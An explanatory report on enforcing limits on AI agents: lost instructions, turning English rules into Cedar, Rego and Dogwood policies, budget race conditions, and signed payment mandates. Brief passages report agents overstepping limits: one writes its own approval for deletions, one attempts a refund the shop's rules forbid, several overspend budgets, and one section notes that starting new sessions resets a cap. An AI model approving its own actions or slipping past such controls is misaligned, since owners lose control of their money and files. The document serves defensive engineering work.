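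Their most effective remedy was to keep constraints out of the summary. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the program adds after every summary. This kept 90% to 95% of constraints and raised compliance to between 93% and 96%. It did worst with action constraints, the kind most likely to protect money or files, and missed about 12% of them. The small model also leaves out an instruction when it is unclear whether the user meant it to last, so a limit can be lost without an error.

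A user can do something similar by hand in Claude Code, which re-reads a project's main instruction file after compaction. Anthropic advises moving instructions there if they exist only in the conversation. OpenClaw's current version keeps a copy of the user's active request and displays a warning if a summary fails its quality checks. Those checks cover the summary's structure, pending requests and exact identifiers, so they could easily miss a standing instruction such as "don't delete anything".

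All these remedies only keep the written limit in the model's context. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for something that must never happen and recommends a check that runs as code.

### Which sentences can become code

In StateGate, Huang and colleagues use four tests to decide whether a sentence can be turned into a check. The sentence needs a criterion that a machine can apply, which rules out matters of taste and trade-offs. It must concern something that leaves evidence, which excludes private reasoning. It must apply at a boundary between stages of the work, because a program stops the agent only there, so a one-off requirement within a stage fails. Finally, it must be possible to delete the sentence without losing meaning, so a sentence that also provides background knowledge fails.

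If a sentence passes, the developer specifies when to check, what evidence to read and what condition to apply. The condition can concern a recorded value, the current state of the work, a count, or the tools the agent is allowed to use.

Applied to five things a user might say, with each payment, transfer or deletion as a boundary, the tests give these results:

| Sentence | Where it belongs | Reason |
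|---|---|---|
| "Spend at most 50 euros" | Code | It passes all four tests once the user says whether the cap covers each purchase or the total |
| "Ask me before deleting anything" | Code | It passes if the developer identifies every tool that can delete |
| "Don't take silly risks" | Text | No machine can decide what counts as silly |
| "Consider two cheaper options before you buy" | Text | Considering leaves no record |
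| "This is for a house deposit, so leave it in savings" | Both | Code can block transfers, but the purpose of the money matters for other decisions |

A developer could easily replace the requirement in the fourth sentence with one that is simpler to check. For example, a program could count the product pages the agent opened, but an agent can open two pages and ignore both. The fifth sentence fails only the deletion test. That test matters to Huang and colleagues because they want to shorten prompts, but an owner who only wants to keep the money from being moved can use the check without deleting the sentence.

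To enforce "ask me before deleting anything", a program needs evidence that the owner approved the deletion, and the agent must not be able to write that evidence itself. StateGate keeps the official record of progress separate from the agent's own claims for the same reason. In the inbox experiment, the agent wrote its own approval, and a program that searched the conversation for a phrase such as "yes, delete them" might have accepted it. A button that only the owner can press would prevent the agent from approving its own deletions this way.

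Huang and colleagues also explain why an agent is less likely to follow many written rules than one. If it follows each of m rules with probability q, and its lapses are independent, it follows all of them with probability qᵐ. With ten rules and q = 0.98, that probability is about 82%. The same formula applies to checks in code, where q is the chance that a check works correctly. The paper's proof that compliance is certain assumes that q is exactly 1. A well-tested check can come close to that, and its reliability does not fall as the conversation grows.

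### What text does better

A fixed rule covers only what its author foresaw. Suppose an agent with a spending cap of 50 euros finds a 30-euro charger on a website that opened last week and lists no address. The cap allows the purchase, but an agent that has also read "don't take silly risks" may well decline it. Nobody could list in advance every kind of purchase that instruction should rule out.

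Rules can also be too strict. The same 50-euro cap blocks a 52-euro ticket for the last train home, which the owner would have been happy to buy. An agent with only the written limit might buy the ticket, or at least ask. But an agent free to make a sensible exception at 52 euros can also justify a poor one at 80. When a mistake would be expensive or irreversible, a refused ticket seems the smaller risk. The owner can reduce that risk by having the program ask for approval above 50 euros instead of refusing.

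Claude Code also offers an option between a written instruction and a coded check. According to Anthropic, a developer can have the program call a model to judge the agent's action at a fixed point, such as before every tool call. The instruction for this judgment sits outside the main conversation, so compaction cannot remove it. An owner could use this option for "don't take silly risks" and an ordinary coded check for the 50-euro limit. The model would then assess the risk before every purchase, though its judgment of what counts as silly might still differ from the owner's.

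## Translating English requirements into policy code

Access rules specify who may do what with which data or account, as in "nurses may read the records of their own patients". Many companies write these rules in code, a practice called policy as code, and a program checks each request against them. Researchers can measure translation from English more exactly for access rules than for investing or gambling rules, because a program can compare two sets of access rules over every possible request. If one set is a trusted reference for what the author meant, the comparison shows whether the other is a faithful translation.

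### One refund rule in two languages

Suppose a shop decides that its AI customer-service "agents may refund up to 500 dollars". In Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, the rule looks like this:

```
permit (principal is Agent, action == Action::"refund", resource is Order)
when { context.amount <= 500 };
```

The first line covers any agent refunding any order. The second adds a condition on the refund amount, in whole dollars. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. A separate file, the schema, lists the kinds of users, objects and actions, and the facts the program has about each, such as an order's total.

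Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source program for such decisions. It expresses the rule this way:

```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.user.role == "agent"
    input.action == "refund"
    input.amount <= 500
}
```

All three conditions must hold for the answer to be yes, and the "default" line makes it no in every other case.

A programmer or a language model could easily write this condition in the Cedar version instead:

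```
when { resource.total <= 500 };
```

This policy also runs, but it compares the limit with the total of the order, not with the refund.

| Request | Correct policy | Wrong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 100 dollars of a 300-dollar order | Allows | Allows |
| Refund 900 dollars of a 900-dollar order | Refuses | Refuses |
| Refund 50 dollars of an 800-dollar order | Allows | Refuses |
| Refund 600 dollars on a 400-dollar order | Refuses | Allows |

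### Compiling, passing tests and being equivalent

A policy compiles if its grammar is correct. In Cedar, it validates if it also uses the schema's names properly. Both versions of the refund rule compile and validate. A policy passes a test if it gives the expected answer to a request the tester chose, and the wrong version would pass tests based on the first two rows of the table. Two policies are equivalent only if they give the same answer to every possible request.

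Nobody can try every request, since there are far too many combinations of amounts and totals. A program known as a solver turns the policies into logical formulas and looks for a request on which they differ. Write a for the refund and t for the order's total. The correct policy allows something that the wrong one refuses if there are values for which

a ≤ 500 and t > 500.

The solver might return a = 50 and t = 800. It then searches in the other direction, for

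a > 500 and t ≤ 500,

and might return a = 600 and t = 400. Each result is a counterexample, a specific request that the two policies decide differently. If neither search has a solution, the policies are equivalent, and the solver has proved it. As Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers explain in *RAISE* (2026), Cedar's designers deliberately limited the language so that a solver can settle such questions.

Some counterexamples may never occur in practice. If the payment system already rejects refunds larger than the order, the 600-dollar refund on a 400-dollar order is harmless. The 50-dollar refund is still a problem, and customers would soon complain about it.

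The harder problem is that a solver needs a second policy to compare against, and a shop that already had a correct formal version of its rule would not need a translation.

### Small statements, floors and ceilings

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a reference to compare the policy with before it writes the policy. A language model proposes small pieces of the requirements in formal terms, and a person or another model approves or rejects each one.

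The running example is a musician who shares a new album through an app. Band members and the producer may download any track, but no one may download a track under embargo. Fans may stream a track once it is released, and the app should deny everything else.

AutoCedar starts by defining the vocabulary for the rules. In the published run, the model linked each track to an album, each album to a band and each band to its members, so the rule could refer to members of the album's band. If the vocabulary had instead given each user a simple role, such as "band member", a member of any band could have downloaded the album. If a reviewer had approved that role, no later check could have found the mistake, because the checks use the same vocabulary and could not have distinguished one band from another.

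The published policy has a similar weakness. It requires only that a user be a producer, so someone who produced a different album could download this one, yet the policy passed every check. Vatsa and colleagues use this example to show how a later correction works. The reviewer flags the English sentence behind the rule, the system adds the album's producer to the vocabulary, and approvals for the other sentences stand.

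The next step is to decide how the sentences combine. "The producer may also download any track" can mean that the producer qualifies without being a band member, or that only someone who is both a band member and the producer qualifies. The word "also" favours the first reading, but the code must specify one explicitly. The embargo applies to everyone who downloads, including the producer.

The model then writes a short Cedar condition for each requirement, and the reviewer sees it in plain English beside the original sentence. From the approved conditions, ordinary code calculates floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is the most it may allow. For each action, the policy has to satisfy

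floors ⊆ allowed requests ⊆ ceiling,

where ⊆ means "lies within". In the terms of the definition of faithful translation, a floor catches requests that the rule wrongly blocks, and a ceiling catches requests that it wrongly allows.

Downloads have two floors: band members can download tracks that are not under embargo, and so can the producer. The ceiling is the two floors combined, because the document says to deny everything else. If a document does not say whether its list is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer. It would have to ask about the refund rule too, because "agents may refund up to 500 dollars" allows a 300-dollar refund but does not say whether a manager could approve 700.

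Actions that aren't in the document have no ceiling. If the app also had a delete button, a policy that let fans delete tracks could pass every check, even though the document includes a rule to deny everything else.

The model then writes the whole policy, and the solver compares it with each floor and ceiling. To demonstrate a failure, the researchers removed the embargo rule by hand. The solver returned a counterexample in which a producer from outside the band downloads an embargoed track. AutoCedar passed this to the model with the message that its policy was "MORE permissive than the ceiling" and needed tightening. The model can change the policy but not the floors or ceilings, so it cannot pass by weakening the requirement. After 20 failed attempts, the system returns no policy.

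Specific feedback helped GPT-5.5 write policies that stayed within set floors and ceilings. On 100 practice tasks that came with these bounds ready-made, it satisfied all of them in 85 tasks when it had one attempt and saw only the requirement and the schema. It succeeded in 94 when it could revise its policy using the solver's raw output, and in all 100 with AutoCedar's messages. These tasks show that the model can evidently find a policy that meets a formal target, but they don't test whether the target matches the English requirement.

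### How often the policy was the right one

Vatsa and colleagues wrote 200 formal specifications and used ordinary code to convert them into reference policies. A language model then described each specification in English. GPT-6 Luna received the English description and the correct schema and wrote a policy, either directly or through AutoCedar. A solver compared that policy with the reference policy, which GPT-6 Luna had not seen.

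| | Direct generation | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a policy | 200 | 197 |
| Equivalent to the reference | 132 (66%) | 178 (89%) |

All 197 of AutoCedar's policies passed their own checks, but 19, nearly one in ten, were still wrong. This rate is close to a direct measurement of how often translation silently changes intent. In all 19, the mistake was already in the floors or ceilings. In 16, a floor required the policy to allow something that the reference denied. In two, the ceiling excluded something that the reference allowed, and one case had both faults. Most of the errors therefore gave too much access, and errors of that kind produce no complaints.

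The 89% figure probably overstates how well the system would perform in practice. The English came from precise specifications, so it was more explicit than most real documents, and the correct schema removed the risk of a vocabulary error like the one with the band.

A second test included that risk. It used published requirements for three systems that handled university course registration, conference paper reviews, and health records. Each method generated its own schema and policy. The researchers then used 316 requests with known answers to check whether the schema could express each request and whether the policy decided it correctly.

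| System | Requests | Direct: expressible, correct | AutoCedar: expressible, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course registration | 67 | 47, 42 | 58, 58 |
| Conference reviewing | 41 | 17, 16 | 31, 31 |
| Health records | 208 | 189, 51 | 181, 179 |
| Total | 316 | 253, 109 | 270, 268 |

AutoCedar decided 85% of requests correctly and direct generation 34%, counting requests that a schema could not express as failures. Much of the gap comes from the health records system, where direct generation used broad, generic categories. Its schema there could express more requests than AutoCedar's but lacked the distinctions needed to decide them. On the other two systems, direct generation correctly decided 58 of the 64 requests it could express, so a different set of documents might produce a much smaller gap.

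AutoCedar's remaining weakness was also its vocabulary. It decided almost every request it could express, but it could not express 46 of the 316, partly because some of the source sentences describe workflows rather than access. A request it cannot express is easier to notice than a wrong decision, because a developer who tries to enter it will find that the necessary field is missing.

In a separate study, 14 people compared the two methods' policies for particular requests and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. The study did not test how well human reviewers judge the small statements that everything else depends on.

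### Scores that measure different things

Percentages reported for other translation systems look comparable. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a program that splits a sentence into parts, such as the user, the action, the resource and any conditions, and has a model write Rego from them. The program accepted 389 sentences from a standard collection, and 371 of the resulting policies (95.3%) compiled. Of those, 82.2% passed a positive test (a request the policy should allow) and 98.9% passed a negative test (a request it should refuse).

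Even a policy that refuses everything would pass the negative test. Both tests also come from the same extracted parts as the code. If the program drops "for their own patients" when it splits the sentence, the phrase will be missing from both the policy and the tests, and the policy will pass. When fixed rules rather than a model generated the tests, only 62.1% of policies passed the positive test. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy mainly blame poor tests for the failures, which is another reason not to treat the pass rate as a measure of faithful translation.

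In a later paper, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) compared a more elaborate version of their pipeline with a single prompt to the same model. They counted a policy as correct if it compiled and passed a style checker and both tests. The pipeline produced correct policies for 50.3% of 372 sentences, and the single prompt for 15.3%. Most of the difference arose because the single prompt produced code for only 77 sentences. On those 77, it was correct 74.0% of the time and the pipeline 90.9%.

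Their paper describes four mistakes that compile without any error:

- The sentence forbids something, but the code contains no active prohibition.
- The code drops a qualification such as "for their team".
- "The assigned nurse" becomes any nurse.
- The code lacks the "default" line, so a request that matches no rule gets no answer, which some applications treat as permission.

The pipeline's special checks for words about ownership and status worked on all five ownership sentences and all nine status sentences. But the pipeline also adjusts its tests to fit the code. Suppose a sentence lets nurses read only their own team's records, and the code omits the team restriction. A test with a nurse from another team would expose the mistake, because the policy would allow a request it should refuse. The repair step treats the test as faulty and changes the request, perhaps by making the nurse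 a receptionist. The policy then refuses the request and passes the test. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy state that their measure does not establish that a policy is equivalent to the original intent.

Zhou and colleagues use a stricter test. A model receives the English requirement and the schema, then writes one policy without feedback. The policy counts as correct only if it passes every check in a hidden target, which has nearly eight checks on average across the whole dataset. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 98% of 375 requirements but passed every check for only 34%. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar for 100% and passed every check for 31%, although it passed 73% of the individual checks.

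One of their examples shows how a single missing condition can make a policy permit what it should forbid. A company lets its finance managers issue payments only during business hours. Someone must also have approved the invoice, unless the manager is on the company network. A natural way to write the network exception is as a second "permit" rule, but that rule must repeat the business-hours condition. Otherwise, a manager on the company network can issue payments at midnight.

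Small open models trained on verified policies met the full target for 47% to 48% of the requirements. Showing one such model its failed checks and counterexamples raised its success rate from 43% to 64%, whereas telling it only that it had failed added two percentage points.

The hidden targets came from AutoCedar, which had 19 wrong targets among the 197 completed reference cases. Zhou and colleagues may therefore have marked some correct policies as wrong and some incorrect ones as right. The trained models may also have learned AutoCedar's way of reading ambiguous sentences, which would raise their scores without making them more faithful.

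*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that inferred rules from code, comments and documentation in 228 public software projects, rather than translating a list of requirements. After automatic repairs, 99% to 100% of its policies were valid. Other models wrote test requests from the same material, and the policies matched these tests on 82.0% to 86.5% of requests in Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% in Rego. In OpenFGA, a language based on relationships such as ownership, agreement was 98.2% to 99.6%, probably because the tests were simpler. About 82% of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more.

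In one photo-sharing project, the developers allowed a single named user to view an album whose name suggested it was public. The generated policy let any logged-in user view it and passed every test. Mostofa and colleagues see this as a useful generalisation, and it may be, but a developer who had meant only one person would have received no warning. The developers' own policies were also an unreliable reference, since between 41% and 56% of them, depending on the language, failed the official validator, in at least one case because of a missing configuration file.

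| Study | What counts as a success | Out of | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vatsa and colleagues | Same answer as the reference on every request | 200 requirements | 89% |
| Vatsa and colleagues | Correct answer to one request | 316 requests | 85% |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, Prose2Policy | Allows one generated request | 371 compiled policies | 82% |
| Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, later pipeline | Compiles and passes a style check and two generated tests | 372 sentences | 50% |
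| Zhou and colleagues, trained models | Passes every check in a generated target at the first attempt | 375 requirements | 47–48% |
| Mostofa and colleagues, Cedar | Same answer as another model's test | 1,060–1,213 requests | 82–87% |

Ranking these systems by score would be a mistake because their tests differ. A policy that answers 85% of requests correctly fails an equivalence test, since a single wrong answer is enough to fail. Scores also depend on the denominator: 305 of Prose2Policy's policies passed the positive test, which is 82% of those that compiled but only 63% of the 485 sentences in the original collection. AutoCedar's 89% is the best available estimate of how often the translation is faithful, because it is the only one of these scores that comes from comparing whole policies with an independent reference.

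### A risk control that the code disabled

A firm can choose the right rule and still enforce a different one if its code handles the numbers wrongly. This happened at AXA Rosenberg, which managed money for institutional investors, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011). The firm's software picked shares largely without human involvement. One component rated how attractive companies were, and another, the Risk Model, measured risks such as too much money in one industry or country. A third, the Optimizer, weighed attractiveness against risk and recommended a portfolio.

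In April 2007 the firm introduced a new Risk Model. Some of its components sent risk to the Optimizer as percentages and others as decimals, so the Optimizer had to convert the decimals before using them. The programmers who linked the Risk Model to the Optimizer made a mistake, and the decimals were not converted. Without the conversion, a 5% risk sent as 0.05 looks a hundred times smaller than one sent as 5. The Optimizer therefore gave too little weight to risks that many companies share, including industry and country risks. According to the SEC, the error effectively eliminated one of the model's key risk controls.

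The software kept producing portfolios. Simulations the firm ran before the launch did not reveal the mistake, and nobody independently checked the programmers' code. Clients complained about poor returns and about holding too much in certain industries, a symptom of the error, but they could not see the cause. An employee found it in June 2009 while comparing the next version of the Risk Model with the current one. Like a solver's comparison, this one worked because two versions that should have agreed gave different results.

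The error affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. It went undetected for more than two years. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) finds that Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, then told employees to keep quiet about the error and leave it in place until the new version was ready. The firm finished correcting it in November 2009 and told clients in April 2010. The companies and Rosenberg settled the cases without admitting or denying the findings.

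The refund rule could fail in the same way. Suppose its author thinks the payment system reports amounts in cents and writes 50,000 as the limit, meaning $500, but the system reports dollars. The policy would then allow refunds of up to $50,000. Cedar's validator would not catch the error, because cents and dollars are both whole numbers. If the reference policy contained the same assumption, a solver would prove the two policies equivalent.

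An ordinary test of the complete system would catch this if someone sent a 600-dollar refund through the real payment software and checked that the policy refused it. AXA Rosenberg could have run a similar test by raising the stated risk of one industry and checking whether the recommended portfolio held less of that industry.

### From access rights to losses

These translation studies use access requirements taken from organisations or written to resemble theirs. They don't test how well a system would translate one person's attitude to loss.

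An access request usually contains the facts needed to decide it, such as who is asking and for what, but whether a purchase will break a 10% loss limit depends on future prices. Zhou and colleagues also excluded requirements that need a history of past actions or a running total, so their data has no equivalent of "spend at most 200 euros a week".

In the 200 test cases, each English sentence described an existing formal rule, so its translation had a right answer. An investor who says "I can't lose more than 10%" has no formal rule in mind, and the sentence doesn't specify where to measure the loss from or what to do when it reaches 10%. For such a sentence, 89% is probably too optimistic, even with the same software.

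However, some of an owner's instructions to an agent are ordinary access rules, such as "never trade options" or "don't sell anything without my approval". The results should carry over fairly well to these, especially if the vocabulary is fixed. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on 1,024 cases from one invented organisation, all using the same schema and six actions. Its success rate on new combinations of rules rose from 8% to 95%. A broker whose agents can take only a few kinds of action could try the same approach.

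Counterexamples might also help owners who cannot read Cedar. A program could ask them whether the agent may buy another 500 euros' worth of shares when the account stands at 10,700 euros, down from a peak of 12,000. Most owners could answer that, and if the rule produced a different result, it would need correcting before the agent placed an order. AutoCedar shows its counterexamples to the model that writes the policy, so its results do not measure how well owners would answer such questions.

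## Limits on running totals

A cap of 50 euros per purchase lets an agent spend 1,000 euros in 20 purchases. Every purchase passes the check, so nothing warns an owner who had a weekly budget in mind. A cap on the size of each share order has the same weakness, because an agent can build up a large holding through many small orders.

A budget limits a sum. If L is the limit, S the amount already spent in the period and a the price of the next purchase, the program should allow the purchase only if

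S + a ≤ L.

The running total S changes with every purchase, so some program has to keep track of it, and Cedar does not. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar always gives the same answer to the same request, whatever the agent did earlier. A Cedar rule can therefore enforce a budget only if another program supplies S.

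### Two helpers and one balance

Even a correct running total can fail to enforce a limit when several agents spend at once. Suppose the budget is 100 euros, 80 have been spent, and two helper agents each try to spend 15. Both check the total before either has paid. Each finds that its own purchase would bring the total to 95, which is within the limit, so both pay and the total reaches 110.

The remedy is to reserve money before spending it. If R is the sum of all open reservations, the condition becomes

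S + R + a ≤ L.

The program must check this condition and make the reservation in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, both helpers could still check the condition before either makes its reservation. Programmers often do this with a lock, which makes the second helper wait until the first has finished with the counter.

| Event | Check, spend, then record | Check and reserve, then spend |
|---|---|---|
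| First helper asks for 15 | Finds 80 and goes ahead | Reserves 15, which commits 95 |
| Second helper asks for 15 | Finds 80 and goes ahead | Gets a refusal, because 95 + 15 = 110 |
| Total at the end | 110 | 95 |

If a payment fails, the program releases the reservation. Reserving is harder when nobody knows the price in advance. AI companies charge by the token, so the cost of a call to a model depends on the length of the answer. The program has to reserve a high estimate and release what is left over.

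### Sixty-three overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects cases of agents overspending on such calls. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 software projects for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. Of these, 63 describe confirmed overruns between 2023 and 2026. Most of the others are requests for a missing budget feature or developers' admissions that it was missing. The largest loss was about 2,000 euros, and one Claude Code user spent 235 dollars in four days because of a compaction loop.

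The most common cause across the 110 reports was an agent that kept retrying a failed step (27 reports), followed by trouble seeing what a run cost (22). In 13 reports the context kept growing, in 12 the software had no overall budget, and in 11 an agent had handed work to several helpers. These counts are rough because two people who sorted the reports independently agreed only moderately on the causes.

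Khan selected projects partly because they had such problems, so the catalogue cannot be used to estimate how common overruns are. In a separate sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without the search terms, 12 had similar reports.

Khan then reproduced the helpers' timing error with three agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent checked the shared total, called the model and then recorded the cost, which is a common way to write such code. Each call cost 23 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. The safer versions reserved an estimated 31 units per call.

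| How the three agents shared the budget | Cap | Average spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check, call, then record | 60 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Reserve first, with a lock | 60 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Split the budget in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split the budget in advance | 100 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. They show how the error happens, but not how often it happens in practice. The faulty code stays within budget when the cap is 69 or more, so a developer who tested it with a cap of 100 would have found nothing wrong.

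The safer versions also blocked work that fit within the limit. Two calls would have used 46 of the 60 units, but their reservations totaled 62, so the lock let only one agent proceed. Splitting the 60 units among three agents gave each 20, less than the estimate for a call, so none could start.

Khan proposes writing the budget in Rust, a programming language that can stop a program from copying a value. An agent can spend from its budget or split it with helpers. If a programmer tries to give two helpers the same budget, or to use a budget after splitting it, the code does not compile. This prevents the timing error within one Rust program, even if the programmer forgets to use locks.

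The protection does not ensure that the cap is right or that the estimates are high enough. Some models produce hidden reasoning that is billed but that the estimate may not cover, and a provider can raise its prices during a session. The protection also doesn't extend to agents in separate programs. None of the 21 projects is written in Rust, and a correctly locked Python counter kept to the cap just as well, as did a four-line counter for a single agent.

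Some developers limit the number of steps instead, assuming this will limit the cost. In Khan's tests of a retry loop, spending under such limits exceeded the money cap by up to 1,395%.

### Dividing a budget among agents

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a system for sharing a budget among agents. It opens with a case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. In the system, a coordinating agent gives each worker a share, and the shares together may not exceed the total budget. For example, three workers might each get 30,000 tokens from a budget of 100,000, leaving 10,000 in reserve. If the first worker finishes after using 20,000, its unused 10,000 go back to the reserve, which then holds 20,000 for any worker that needs more.

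In 50 trials, the agents' shares never added up to more than the total. Token use is harder to control than allocation. One agent with a share of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program stopped it. The program learns how many tokens a call used only when the call ends, so it can block the next call but cannot stop a large one partway through. An owner who needs a firm cap has to leave room for one more call or limit the length of each answer.

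### Rules about what happened before

Some limits depend on the order of actions and not on a total, such as "check who the customer is before you open their order". Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a system with a small language for such rules. "Before" requires an earlier action, "After" requires a later one, and other terms cover fixed sequences and conditions that must hold every time. Agent-C translates the rules into logical formulas and then handles each action as follows:

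1. The model proposes an action, such as opening an order.
2. Agent-C adds the action provisionally to the record of what the agent has done, and looks up relevant facts, such as whose order it is.
3. A solver checks whether the extended record still satisfies the rules.
4. If it does, the action goes ahead. If not, the model has to propose another, and after a set number of failures it receives an error message.

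In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. The shop's rules allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had these rules in its instructions but still tried to send the money to PayPal. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

| Model | Followed the rules, alone | With Agent-C | Completed tasks within the rules, alone | With Agent-C |
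|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Newer models may do better alone, but the 100% comes from the design and does not depend on the model. Kamath and colleagues also report that leading models can translate English into Agent-C's language, but the figures in the table do not measure how faithful those translations are.

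Agent-C's main terms describe order and conditions, not sums. To enforce a weekly budget, a developer could add a function that checks whether the next payment fits within it. The solver would have to rely on that function's answer without checking it, so a timing error inside the function would go undetected.

### Cumulative limits in Dogwood

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a service that can add up an agent's past actions itself. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that intercepts each tool call an agent makes and checks it against the customer's policies. Customers can write these policies in Cedar or in Dogwood, a newer language that extends Cedar with conditions on the agent's earlier actions.

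An example rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* forbids a transfer if it would bring the total for the last five minutes to 3,000 or more. With transfers of 1,000 each, the gateway allows two and refuses the third because the total would reach exactly 3,000. An owner who said "up to 3,000" would want all three allowed, which requires ">" instead of ">=". Both versions are valid code.

What the rule adds up matters even more. The service records one event when an agent requests a transfer and another when the transfer succeeds. Suppose the cap is 5,000 dollars and an agent requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at the same moment. According to InfoQ, a rule that adds up successful transfers allows all three because none has succeeded yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. Counting requests works much like a reservation, except that a failed transfer still counts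 toward the cap until it drops out of the time window.

AWS's pages appear to disagree about whether a refused transfer counts toward a running total. The documentation says the service records a request event for each "authorized" request, but AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that denied attempts count. If an agent has moved 45,000 dollars under a cap of 50,000 and is refused a transfer of 10,000, it could still move 5,000 if only authorized requests count. If denied attempts count, the total is already 55,000 and the gateway refuses the 5,000 transfer.

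Dogwood cannot currently enforce "spend at most 200 euros a week" in this service. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives a maximum window of 24 hours, and the total covers only one session, which is a series of calls under the same identifier. The calling program chooses that identifier and can reset the total by choosing a new one, so an agent that can start its own sessions can override the budget. AWS warns that such limits are no defence against a determined caller.

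Changing a rule also ends all open sessions, and the next session begins with an empty history. Suppose an agent has spent 150 euros under a daily cap of 200 when its owner lowers the cap to 180. The agent can then spend another 180 euros that day, for a total of 330, which is more than the old cap allowed.

### From an English budget to a Dogwood rule

Customers can also have a language model draft Dogwood rules from an English document. The service splits the document into individual requirements and sets aside those that Dogwood cannot express. It translates the rest and runs each draft through a compiler, which checks that the grammar is valid and that the tools and fields in the rule exist. If a draft fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to a set number of times.

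In one AWS example, a bank's rule blocks a transfer if it would bring the total transferred in the past 12 hours above $50,000. The rule does not specify whether failed transfers count. The draft counts every attempt, which AWS considers the safer reading for a cap. AWS advises authors to state in the document whether failed transfers count, what the time window is, whose transfers to add up, and whether a total of exactly $50,000 is allowed.

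AWS returns each compiled rule beside its English sentence so that a person can compare their meanings. For Cedar drafts, it also uses automated reasoning to look for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. According to InfoQ, these analysis tools do not work on Dogwood's conditions about past actions. An owner can therefore get more help checking a cap on one purchase than a cap on total spending.

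Customers can run a rule in a trial mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them. This would reveal a cap that is far too low, but probably not a timing error that occurs only when several payments coincide.

The list of requirements that the service rejects is useful because it shows an owner which limits need another control. AWS gives the example of at most ten transfers a day across all of a customer's sessions, which no rewording can make enforceable. If the service had produced a per-session rule instead, the rule would have compiled but enforced the wrong limit.

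### What the owner still has to decide

Even with a reliable counter, "200 euros a week" leaves several questions open.

| Question | Example | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Do refunds count? | The agent returns a coat that cost 150 euros and wants shoes for 100 | A gross budget refuses, but a net one allows it |
| Do failed payments count? | A payment of 150 euros fails and the agent tries again | Counting attempts blocks the second try |
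| Which agents share the budget? | Two agents each want to spend 150 euros | A shared total blocks one, but separate totals allow both |

Like a deposit limit, a weekly budget can reset on a calendar date or roll forward. Dogwood's windows roll forward, and AWS says a limit that resets on a calendar date needs a different control. With a net budget, the owner also has to decide when a refund frees up money. Counting the refund after the shop has paid it is safer than counting it when the agent sends the coat back, because the shop may reject the return.

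The owner must also decide what happens to unfinished work when the agent reaches a limit. Ye and Tan had agents write and revise code with and without a budget. The agents with a budget used 90% fewer tokens and solved 52.9% of the problems, compared with 60.0% for those without. The difference in success could be due to chance, and the agents without a budget were also allowed twice as many rounds of revision. An unsolved programming problem costs little beyond the tokens, but half-finished purchases can be expensive.

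Suppose an agent has 300 euros to book a trip. It pays 220 for a nonrefundable flight, then finds that the cheapest hotel costs 110. The program blocks the hotel booking to stay within the budget, but the owner now has a flight and nowhere to stay. If the agent had priced the whole trip and tried to reserve 330 euros before buying anything, the program would have blocked the request while the owner could still cancel the trip for free.

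## Spending limits in signed payment mandates

When an agent buys something from an outside shop, neither the shop nor the customer's payment company knows what the customer told the agent. They need proof that the customer agreed to the purchase, especially if the customer wasn't present to approve it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in September 2025, provides this proof with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay.

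A digital signature is a code that a program computes from a document and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify it, and changing even one character of the document makes the verification fail. A signed mandate therefore protects a spending limit from later tampering by the agent or anyone else, but not from being wrong when the user signed it.

### One purchase with the user away

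Suppose concert tickets go on sale at midnight. A user asks a shopping agent for two "good seats under 300 dollars, refundable, nothing risky" and goes to bed. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate limits what it may buy and from whom, and the payment mandate limits how it may pay. Both are "open", which means they contain conditions for a purchase that doesn't exist yet.
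2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, shows the drafts to the user.
3. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them. Each mandate names the agent's public key, so a thief who copies it cannot use it.
4. At midnight the agent picks two seats, and the merchant sends back a signed checkout with the items and the price.
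5. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this exact purchase and attaches the open ones.
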